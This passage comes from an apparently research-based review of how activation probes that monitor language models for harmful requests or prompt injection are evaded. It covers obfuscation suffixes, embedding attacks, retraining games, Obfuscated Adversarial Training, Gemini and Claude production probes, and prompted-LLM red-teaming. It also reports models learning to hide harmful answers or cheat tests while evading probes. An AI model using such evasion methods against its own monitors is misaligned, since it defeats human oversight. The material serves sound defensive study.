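Jahed and Alouani used only the obfuscation loss from the attacker's joint problem. Their search lowered the probes' scores and relied on the injected text to produce the behaviour. This made the attack easier, which may be why they found a single text suffix that worked on many inputs. Bailey and colleagues, who also had to jailbreak the model, did not find one. Using only this loss also means the suffix could have evaded the probes by keeping the model from retaining the injected instruction, which would have left less for the probes to detect.

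Jahed and Alouani looked at the models' answers to several prompts but reported no success rates. Llama-3 behaved much as it had without the suffix and still followed some of the injected instructions. Phi-3 usually ignored the user's request and wrote about words from the suffix. In their example, the injected instruction asked for a function that squares a number. Without the suffix, Phi-3 answered the user's question and then wrote the function in Python. With the suffix, it did not answer the question and wrote a squaring function for a MySQL database, followed by irrelevant explanations.

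The researchers argue that the attacker may still benefit if the user's request goes unanswered. This is true if the attacker only wants to cause disruption, but one who wants the model to forward a confidential file needs it to carry out that specific instruction, and the study doesn't show how often it would. The uncertainty is greatest for Phi-3, the only model on which they tested the defence. Direct attacks that had to preserve the injected task might be even harder, which would favour the defender, but the original evasion rate of 93.91% would probably have been lower too.

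### Why altered activations were a poor substitute

A defender can retrain a probe by altering activations directly, without searching for any text. But the probes that Jahed and Alouani trained this way flagged 82% of harmless texts and an average of only 70% of attacks across the ten test suffixes.

Jahed and Alouani suggest that the altered activations were too different from those that real suffixes produce. The mathematics of a linear probe supports this. Within a given size limit, the change that misleads the probe most is the same for every activation, a fixed shift in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The defender therefore trains the probe on a shifted copy of the poisoned examples. If the shift is large enough, the copy overlaps with the clean examples, and the probe can flag the copy only by flagging clean text too. This may be why the probes on the two earliest layers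 flagged every clean text.

A real suffix changes activations through the model's own computation, so the changes at one layer help determine those at the next. An artificial attack that shifts activations directly, within a set limit, can therefore produce many shifts that no text could cause, and training a probe to resist them leads to more false alarms. A real suffix can also move activations much further than that limit in directions the artificial attack never uses. Training on realistic attacks requires running inputs through the model, which takes more compute but gives the probe the right examples.

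### Does the attacker win by moving last?

The attacker usually gets to see the defence before choosing an attack. To find out how much this matters, let d(p, a) be the share of harmful requests that probe p catches under attack a, counting only attacks that preserve the harmful behaviour. Then

max_p min_a d(p, a) ≤ min_a max_p d(p, a)

On the left side of the inequality, the defender chooses a probe first and the attacker responds with the attack that is worst for that probe. On the right, the attacker chooses first and the defender responds. The inequality means that neither player does worse by moving second.

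For example, suppose there are two attacks and two probes, and each probe catches a different attack completely and misses the other. Recall is 0% if the defender chooses a probe first, because the attacker then picks the attack it misses, and 100% if the attacker chooses first. If the false alarms are acceptable, the defender can instead run both probes and flag a text when either one fires. Recall is then 100% whoever moves first, because moving last gives no advantage when one defence catches every attack.

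The attacker and defender alternate moves in the repeated game, so the result depends on when the experimenters measure it. The probe has perfect recall just after retraining, but its recall collapses after the next attack. The second measurement is the relevant one for a deployed probe, because the attacker chooses an input after the defender has chosen the probe.

Acting after the attacker doesn't help the defender much without examples of the attack. The defender did so in the backdoor experiments and still lost. Gupta and Jenner got a similar result when they retrained a mean-pooled linear probe on a model that had learned to evade the old one. The new probe had higher recall, but the model could still evade probes of the same design if their training data did not include the answers it gave when triggered. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave the defender activations from confirmed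 evasions, recall rose to 98.6%. They point out that a defender who can confidently identify these evasions would have little need for the probe.

The repeated game favors the defender because the defender sees every successful attack immediately. In practice, the probe does not flag a successful attack, so the defender has to learn about it another way, perhaps from a second monitor, a user report or an internal test. An embedding attack on an ordinary linear probe took about ten minutes. If the defender needs a week to notice the attack and retrain, the attacker can use it for almost the entire week and then find a replacement in a few more minutes. The attacker's advantage comes from secrecy and speed as much as from the order of moves.

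Before deployment, a defender can reduce the delay by repeatedly attacking and retraining their own probe until attacks become difficult. This is sensible, but the results of Bailey and colleagues suggest that, for input-based probes, an attacker with full access would still succeed after 70 such rounds.

### Why repeated retraining may never settle

An attacker and a defender who keep improving against each other can fail to reach a stable point, even when the defender is training a linear classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a game in which the attacker can shift each input feature by a limited amount and the defender retrains only on the latest attack.

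Suppose a feature averages +0.01 on harmful examples and −0.01 on benign ones, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02 in either direction. The classifier first learns that a positive value indicates harm, so the attacker shifts the harmful examples down to −0.01 and the benign ones up to +0.01. Retraining teaches the classifier the opposite rule, that a negative value indicates harm. The attacker then shifts the original examples the other way, raising the harmful ones to +0.03 and lowering the benign ones to −0.03. Retraining restores the first rule, and the classifier keeps switching between two rules that the attacker can defeat.

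Balcan and colleagues prove that the game does have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change, and that the classifier there gives no weight to any feature the attacker can shift this far. In one of their experiments, a single feature that the attacker could not reverse predicted the correct label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features like the one above were nearly perfect when combined. Training in turns produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. When they solved for the worst case directly, accuracy was about 70% under attack and also about 70% on clean data, 30 percentage points lower than with training in turns.

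This cycle does not explain why Bailey and colleagues' defender kept losing, because that defender trained on all the old attacks. In the example, training on both the original data and the first attack would bring the feature's average to zero for both classes, and the classifier would learn to ignore the feature. In the 70-round game, the probe still detected every earlier attack, so the attacker had to find a new one each time. The proof is mainly a warning to defenders who retrain only on the most recent attack to save effort.

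The equilibrium is more relevant to activation probes than the cycle. A probe can be robust only if it relies on a feature that the attacker cannot change without spoiling the harmful behaviour. If the model's activations contain such a feature, repeated retraining might eventually make the probe rely on it, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Otherwise, retraining can continue forever without producing a robust probe. An equilibrium may not even exist. According to Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues showed in 2020 that a similar game has none when neither player randomises and the attacker has a reason to leave some inputs alone.

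The 70-round game can't show whether a robust feature exists that the probe had not yet found. The obfuscation tax on SQL is the best evidence that such a feature exists for difficult tasks. There is much less reason to expect one for harmful requests, where the attacker lost little by evading the probes.

### The record of broken defences

The history of image classifiers is a reason for caution about any defence that has survived only a few attacks. By 2017, researchers had proposed many detectors for adversarial images (pictures with small changes that cause a wrong classification). Some of these detectors read a network's internal state, as probes do. That year, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods by attacking the classifier and the detector together, the same approach as an obfuscation attack. Adaptive attacks also broke later defences, including thirteen in a 2020 study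 by Tramèr and colleagues.

Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has repeated the mistake, and that defence testing in 2025 was worse than it had been for images a decade earlier. Most new defences were tested against either a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search not adapted to them. The researchers broke twelve defences, three of which were models trained on examples of attacks. One of these three had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of injections, which rose to 96% when the attacker could adapt. The researchers also attacked four separate classifiers that screen text for injections, and succeeded at least 71% of the time against each. None of the twelve was an activation probe, so although these results show that weak tests are unreliable, they don't measure how easily a retrained probe would fail.

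*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites universal suffixes that evaded activation-based detectors, and a study that bypassed all eight of the injection defences it examined. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter could look for the secret the attacker wanted. A probe for harmfulness has no such fixed target, although a generation-based probe comes closer to one than an input-based probe does.

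Adversarial training has had some success with images. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones, but training on fresh attacks, optimised inside the training loop, makes models robust. Even then, it protects only against the kind of attack that the defender used. The 70-round game is closer to training on fresh attacks than Jahed and Alouani's single retraining is, because each attack targeted the current probe, but it used far fewer attacks than the image method. With a training set of 50,000 images, the image method creates 50,000 new attacks in each pass through the data, whereas the probes were trained on about 70, although each of those covered many requests.

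Retraining against more attacks might therefore produce a better probe. But the comparison with image classifiers is limited, because adversarial training can change all of a classifier's layers, which lets it learn features that are harder to manipulate. A retrained probe can only combine the activations that the model already produces. If the attacker can control all of the useful ones, the defender has to change the model itself.

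## Retraining the model so that a fixed probe keeps working

Obfuscated Adversarial Training (OAT) keeps the probe fixed and changes the activations it reads. Bailey and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with logistic regression probes for harmfulness.

### The training loop

OAT has four steps:

1. The defender trains a probe to separate harmful from benign activations, then freezes it.
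2. For each harmful request in a batch, the defender searches for an embedding attack that jailbreaks the current model and evades the frozen probe.
3. The defender updates the model's weights so that the probe scores the attacked activations as harmful again and still scores benign ones as benign.
4. The defender returns to step 2 with a new batch and the updated model.

The update in step 3 minimises

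L_robust + λ · L_KL

Here L_robust is the frozen probe's classification loss on a mix of benign and attacked examples. L_KL is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's, and λ sets its weight. The penalty discourages changes that lower the probe's loss but ruin the model's answers. Bailey and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's own. They made 2,048 updates, each after a new attack of 32 gradient steps, for a total of about 65,000 attack steps.

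If an attack makes harmful and benign activations overlap in every direction the probe can use, retraining the probe can't separate them, but OAT can move them apart again. However, the defender needs control of the model's weights and has to check afterwards that the model still performs well on ordinary tasks. Bailey and colleagues did not report this check for their OAT model. Other probes on the same model may need refitting, because OAT changes the activations they read.

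OAT's objective rewards the model for showing a harmfulness signal whenever it gives a harmful answer, but doesn't make the answer depend on the signal. If the model computes the two separately, an attacker can suppress the signal and still get the harmful answer.

### What a 64-fold increase buys

During training, the probe got better at detecting the short attacks that OAT uses. Bailey and colleagues then ran a much longer attack on the finished model, using one sequence of vectors that had to work for every request.

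| Model | Gradient steps | Time on one GPU | Jailbreak rate | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256 | about 10 minutes | 95% | 0% |
| After OAT | 16,384 | about 10 hours | 35% | 0% |

The number of steps rose by a factor of 16,384 / 256 = 64. The attack on the OAT model also jailbroke far fewer requests, so this factor understates the benefit to the defender. But Bailey and colleagues expect that a longer attack, or one that gave more weight to the jailbreak, would succeed on more than 35% of requests. An attacker could also prepare several attacks and try each in turn. If their failures were independent, three attacks at 35% would together work on 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, of requests, but they would probably fail on many of the same ones.

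How much the increase matters depends on how much computing time the attacker has. The next table shows how many attacks different attackers could complete, assuming each attack runs on a single GPU.

| Attacker's budget | Attacks on the original model | Attacks on the OAT model |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU for an hour | 6 | 0 |
| One GPU for a day | 144 | 2 |
| 100 GPUs for a day | 14,400 | 200 |

OAT would stop an attacker who gives up after an hour, but it would hardly inconvenience anyone else, since renting a GPU for ten hours costs $30 at, say, $3 an hour. The OAT model also falls far short of the 24-hour standard that Nasr and colleagues propose for a secure defence. The vectors from one successful search work on many requests, and anyone with the same access can reuse them.

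The extra time could be more useful to a defender who keeps responding to attacks. Seventy attacks take about 12 hours at ten minutes each, but 29 days at ten hours each. A defender who detects attacks within a day or two might keep up with the slower pace. This assumes the model stays hard to attack after the defender replaces the probe, which is uncertain because OAT fits the model to one probe.

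The increase might also matter more for typed text, where searches are already slower. If it carried over in full, a search that now takes a day would take about two months. Bailey and colleagues did not test this, and they measured the increase for only one model. They suggest studying how the compute needed for an attack grows as the defender trains for longer. If it grows much faster than the compute needed for OAT, a defender could get enough protection by training for longer, but a single comparison can't show whether it does.

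### Inside two OAT-trained models

In a 2026 case study, a researcher examined how OAT fails in two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Each model had an adapter trained with OAT and six frozen linear probes on different layers, which read the answer's tokens. The researcher set the alarm threshold so that 5 of 500 benign examples exceeded it.

The attacker had full access to the model and the probes and could alter the vector of every token in the user's prompt. The table shows how often the probes detected the attack and how harmful the answers were on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Each row covers 60 cases per model (20 harmful prompts, each attacked from three starting points).

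| Attack steps | 1B: detected | 1B: harmfulness | 3B: detected | 3B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 0.68 | 61.7% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 35.0% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

When the attack was optimised against the probes, they detected 0 of 60 cases on each model at the largest budget. When it was optimised only to produce a harmful answer, they detected every case at every budget.

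Evading the probes made the answers somewhat less harmful. In the 1B model, the drop in harmfulness shrank from 0.14 at 32 steps to 0.05 at 256. In the 3B model, it grew from 0.03 to 0.10 at 128 steps and then fell to 0.04. The final figures suggest that part of the obfuscation tax on harmful requests comes from stopping the attack too early.

The adapters did contain a strong signal for the probes. In the parts of each layer that write to the residual stream, the adapter's main output direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 with the probe's direction. Random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near zero. The contribution of one such direction to the probe's score is

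σ · (v · x) · (w · u)

The adapter takes the dot product of its input x with the direction v, multiplies the result by a fixed strength σ, and writes it along the direction u. The probe then takes the dot product of that output with its own direction w, which gives σ(v · x)(w · u). OAT made w · u large, and an attacker who controls only the prompt can't change it. But the attacker can change x, and if that makes v · x small, the whole product is small.

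This is roughly what happened in the 3B model. The adapter's average contribution rose from 0.062 on ordinary harmful prompts to 0.085 under the 32-step attack, so the adapter resisted at first, but its contribution fell to 0.021 at 256 steps. In the 1B model, the adapter kept resisting but was too weak. Its contribution rose by 0.019 between ordinary prompts and the 256-step attack, while the total output of the same parts of the model moved 0.307 in the harmless direction.

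The researcher also deleted the part of the adapter's output along the probe's direction. Detection under the 32-step attack fell from 21.7% to about 10% in the 1B model and from 61.7% to about 53% in the 3B model, but the answers stayed almost as harmful. This fits the suspicion that OAT teaches the model to add a signal it doesn't need for the answer. The evidence is modest because the deletion changed the probes' scores only slightly and the researcher reused old attacks instead of searching for new ones.

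The study has no matched control, such as the same models with ordinary adapters, so it can't show that OAT caused the signal or made the attacks harder. The researcher had only one trained adapter for each model size and warns against drawing conclusions about larger models or about OAT in general. The 60 cases come from only 20 prompts, so they provide less information than 60 cases from separate prompts would. The 256 steps don't contradict the 16,384 in the earlier experiment, because this attacker could tailor the changes to a single prompt and alter all of its tokens, which is much easier than finding one addition that works for every request.

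### Why robust training can weaken a probe

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) also train a model's internal states, but to prevent harmful answers rather than to help a probe. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* motivates LAT with evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them. OAT borrows LAT's method of alternating attacks with training, but it attacks through the input instead of disturbing the activations directly, and it trains for detection.

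Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak of the circuit-breaker model evaded many probes without using an obfuscation loss, probably because it had to get past the model's own harmfulness detector. If the model scrambles its activations whenever an internal score c(h) exceeds a limit, any attack that produces a coherent harmful answer has to keep c(h) low, so the behaviour loss partly acts as an obfuscation loss. If a probe has learned a direction similar to the one the model uses, its score falls too.

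An ordinary chat model also has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse, yet ordinary jailbreaks rarely evade good probes. This may be because a jailbreak can get past a refusal without hiding the harm. Models rarely refuse once they have begun to answer, so the harm can remain detectable in the activations throughout the answer. A circuit breaker, by contrast, can react at any point in the answer, so the attacker has to keep the harm hidden until the end.

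The LAT model showed the same pattern, and several probes caught none of the jailbreaks even without an obfuscation loss. The explanation is less direct there because LAT doesn't train the model to scramble its activations. In both cases, though, a defender who adds a probe to a robustly trained model can't count on having two independent defenses, since an attack that defeats the robust training may already have weakened the probe.

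Bailey and colleagues think their attack on circuit breakers worked better than the attacks in the developers' own tests because they optimised for a long harmful answer, not just a short phrase of agreement. A low jailbreak rate in a weaker test can therefore hide both the jailbreak and the probe's failure to detect it.

### Later work on models that are easier to monitor

No later study appears to have repeated OAT's cost comparison with a stronger version of the method. The closest alternative is *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), which trains the model to produce a special warning token at any point in a harmful answer. The warning token's score is close to a linear probe on the last layer because, apart from a normalisation step, a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector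 for that token.

The method kept working when the attacker wrote the start of the answer or sampled many answers, but neither attack optimises against the warning. An attacker with access to gradients could add the warning's probability to the loss, just as an obfuscation attack adds the probe's score. The method would have to withstand that attack before a defender could prefer it to OAT.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains the model in the opposite direction from OAT. It tries to make a model safer by penalising it whenever probes score its own answers as harmful or dishonest. This failed with frozen probes. Their loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 because the model had moved its activations across the probes' decision boundary and kept giving harmful answers. OAT can use a frozen probe because it rewards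 the model for being detected, so the model gains nothing during training by evading the probe.

When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the models became less harmful and more honest, and new linear probes could still detect both properties afterwards. On a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals the researchers had removed, the AUROC of a new harmfulness probe was 0.89 before this training and between 0.87 and 0.90 after it. This is encouraging for defenders who worry that safety training will make probes useless, but it isn't evidence of robustness, because AUROC can be high when recall at 1% FPR is poor, and nobody attacked the new probes. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not adapt their jailbreak tests to the defence.

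Training a model against a probe can make it behave better or hide bad behaviour better, and which happens seems to depend on the details. *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes both outcomes in a coding environment where models can cheat by writing the expected test results directly into their programs. Some models stayed honest when trained against a deception detector, while others learned to cheat and evade it.

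The most useful next experiment for OAT would be an adaptive attack with real text. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) provides a template, although its defence is meant to prevent jailbreaks and prompt injections, not to keep a probe accurate. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, a small language model, against each combination of model and defence. Rewarding such an attacker for evading the frozen probe would show whether OAT's 64-fold increase holds when the attacker can only supply text.

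## Tests without gradient access: red-teaming, production probes and typing errors

Most attackers of a deployed probe will have no gradient access and can only type prompts and see how the system responds. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested production probes against such attackers, and other researchers have run smaller tests on open models. The two companies tested their own systems with private data and models, so outsiders can't repeat their tests exactly.

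### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input. The small training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign ones and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

The test prompts were deliberately different from these. Some were close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of code. Others were known jailbreaks applied to harmful requests, or harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

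Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set its threshold to minimise a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The false alarm rate therefore differs between probes, whereas other studies fix it at 1%. All figures in the table are percentages.

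| Classifier | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
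| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Trained as attention, run as MultiMax | 44.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Rolling attention, run as MultiMax | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 2.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

The mean-pooled probe missed 99% of the long attacks, as expected, since averaging over more tokens dilutes the signal from a few harmful ones. The ordinary attention probe missed 88%, probably for a similar reason. If five harmful tokens each have about 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they receive 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 11% in a prompt of 900,000. The attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts, so it didn't have the false-alarm problem that Kramár and colleagues give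 as their reason for replacing softmax weighting.

MultiMax missed 0.4% of the long attacks and the rolling attention probe missed 3%, although neither was trained on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Taking a maximum over so many tokens causes false alarms, however. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long benign prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The rolling probe averages within short windows before taking the maximum and flagged only 1.2%, which makes it more practical.

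The gap between these probes and the mean-pooled one is larger than the effect of pooling alone. The mean-pooled probe was linear, while the newer designs first pass each activation through a small MLP. Kramár and colleagues also say they tuned their training procedure for larger probes. On public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression in earlier work. Comparing rolling attention with ordinary attention is fairer because both use the MLP. The rolling probe did far better on long attacks, but the two performed equally well on known jailbreaks and almost equally well on rewritten attacks.

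AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, started from an attention probe and also arrived at a maximum-based design. But its probe applies a learned linear step after the maximum, and that step can have negative weights, so there is no longer a guarantee that appended text can't lower the score. AlphaEvolve's final design missed 11% of known jailbreaks and an early version missed 42%, compared with 5% for MultiMax. The linear step may not be the cause of the higher miss rates, but a defender who adopts an automatically discovered design should check whether appended text can lower its score.

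### Known jailbreaks and repeated attempts

Kramár and colleagues conclude that known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Their results contain one exception, a probe trained as an attention probe and run as MultiMax, which missed 0.8% of jailbreaks. But it flagged 44% of long benign prompts, so it would be useless in practice.

The probe missed 2.4% of the test set's approximately 17,000 jailbreak prompts, or roughly 400. An attacker needs only one prompt that gets past the probe and also works on the model. Some of the 400 may not have worked on Gemini, since the miss rate measures only the probe's detection and not Gemini's answers. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that some of the prompts are mislabeled.

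A rewritten attack counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This prevents the attacker from succeeding by turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

The attacker originally had ten turns per request and learned after each turn whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Ten independent first attempts worked better, so Kramár and colleagues simplified the attack to a single attempt. AlphaEvolve then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of one attempt from 20% to 26%. If all requests were equally vulnerable, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.74^10, or 95%, of them. The true figure is lower because some requests are harder than others, but an attacker who can keep trying has a large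 advantage over one who tries once.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probes do offer much better accuracy for the money, costing less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model reading the same prompt. When the researchers passed only uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide.

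### How Anthropic combines a probe with a text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar combination, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its linear probe uses activations from every layer and is applied to the whole exchange, including the answer as Claude writes it. Both choices made white-box attacks harder in Bailey and colleagues' experiments.

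The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. If the training treated every token of a harmful exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to suspect innocent openings. Anthropic's researchers therefore average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the loss at each position t by

w_t = e^(z_t / τ) / (e^(z_16 / τ) + … + e^(z_T / τ))

where z_t is the averaged score, T is the length of the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a position that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. In use, the probe keeps a moving average of its token scores and reacts as soon as that average crosses a threshold, so it works much like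 a max-pooled probe with smoothing.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, using a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did almost as well as a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

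In the full system, the probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a fairly low threshold, as happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system also runs the Haiku classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is 1.5 or higher. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives 3, the final score is 1.9 and the system refuses, although the probe alone would have let the exchange through. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so the classifier has prevented a false alarm.

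This works only if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. To test this, the researchers compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the rankings of two text classifiers agreed with each other, although all three were trained on similar data.

A likely explanation is that a text classifier has to work out the meaning of a disguised exchange by itself, whereas the probe reads the activations of the model answering the request. That model has to understand the request to give a useful answer, and it may be much more capable than the classifier. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

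### The gains in robustness and compute

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to find a single jailbreak strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Compute (oldest system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
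|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the table, the system with the probe uses about an eighth as much compute as the one with two text classifiers and about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. The paper also reports a hundredfold saving, but that figure comes from the fixed set of old attacks, not from live traffic. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

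The gain in robustness is much less certain because it depends on a single vulnerability. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the one with two text classifiers, red-teamers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find at most one about 12% of the time. The table therefore supports the claim that adding the probe greatly reduced the system's compute use without an obvious loss of robustness, but it can't show that the probe made the system harder to break.

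No red-teamer found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks because the attackers could adapt to what they saw, but the result still depends on who takes part. The paid red-teamers also failed to find such an attack on the system with two text classifiers, while experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that an automated attack defeated Constitutional Classifiers by learning only whether each input was blocked, though this result may not carry over to the version with the probe.

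Attacks made without gradient access also seem to reduce the model's performance, much like the obfuscation tax. Anthropic's researchers used two attacks that split up requests and disguise answers to ask Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, where guessing would give 25%. The difference between the two suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less. These attacks targeted the older text classifiers, so the tax for evading the probe might be higher or lower.

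### Red-teaming with a prompted language model

An attacker can find a probe's weaknesses by prompting ordinary language models, without professional red-teamers or training runs. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, tried this on a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. The probe, which they built on Llama-3.3-70B following the attention design of McKenzie and colleagues, had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on data unlike its training set.

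In each of 20 rounds, the attacking model wrote five conversations and was then told which ones had fooled the probe. Another model, a chat version of GPT-5, judged whether each conversation was really high-stakes. The table gives the share of these conversations that fooled the probe in the first round and in the second half of the experiment.

| Attacking model | Missed high-stakes cases: first round | Second half | False alarms: first round | Second half |
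|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 20% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

The probe missed serious situations described in a bland, procedural tone, such as a hospital worker's request for a neutral note about mismatched settings on pain medication pumps. It also missed conversations that only hinted at a serious problem. It raised false alarms about harmless text with alarming vocabulary, such as a briefing on a financial crisis that the user had clearly labelled as a class exercise. A probe for the same concept on the smaller model Qwen3-8B raised a similar false alarm about a 99-cent purchase with intimidating legal terms.

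These patterns suggest that the probes relied partly on tone and vocabulary, which an attacker can change without changing the stakes. Blandfort and Graham conclude that a probe shouldn't be the only safeguard where attackers have strong incentives.

The figures are less reliable than the patterns. Results varied widely between runs, and Gemma fooled the probe with 78% of its conversations in one run but none in two others. The judge also made questionable decisions, such as rating a change of mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes. GPT-5 was the best attacker, but the judge was also a version of GPT-5, so some of its success may come from the two models classifying stakes in similar ways.

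Feedback helped GPT-5 a lot here but didn't help the attacker in the Gemini study, probably because the tasks were different. Kramár and colleagues' attacker had to preserve a particular harmful request and get Gemini to answer it. GPT-5 could choose any subject and wrote both sides of the conversation, so once it found a weak spot it could write many variations. When Blandfort and Graham restricted it to particular settings, such as finance or medicine, the Qwen probe's false alarm rate fell from about 68% to about 30%. The probe's miss rate fell much less, from 85% to between 69% and 76%.

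This test included only attention and softmax probes, so it can't rank pooling rules. Gupta and Jenner's reinforcement-learning attack does suggest a ranking, because max-pooled probes withstood it as well as attention probes did, while mean-pooled probes did not. Single-layer linear probes performed worst against the models that McGuinness and colleagues trained to evade unseen probes.

### Typing errors

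Probes can also fail without an attack. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how ordinary typing errors affect probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets.

A single wrong letter rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, more than the typical 35 degrees between the final activations of two unrelated prompts. The effect faded to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to errors near the end of the message, while a probe that reads every token still has many undisturbed activations to use.

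David and colleagues tested this with localised and spread-out errors. The localised errors were three or four small changes to letters, capitals and punctuation, mostly near the end. The spread-out errors were typing mistakes in every second word. The table gives the change in recall at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

| Probe | Localised errors | Spread-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
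| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

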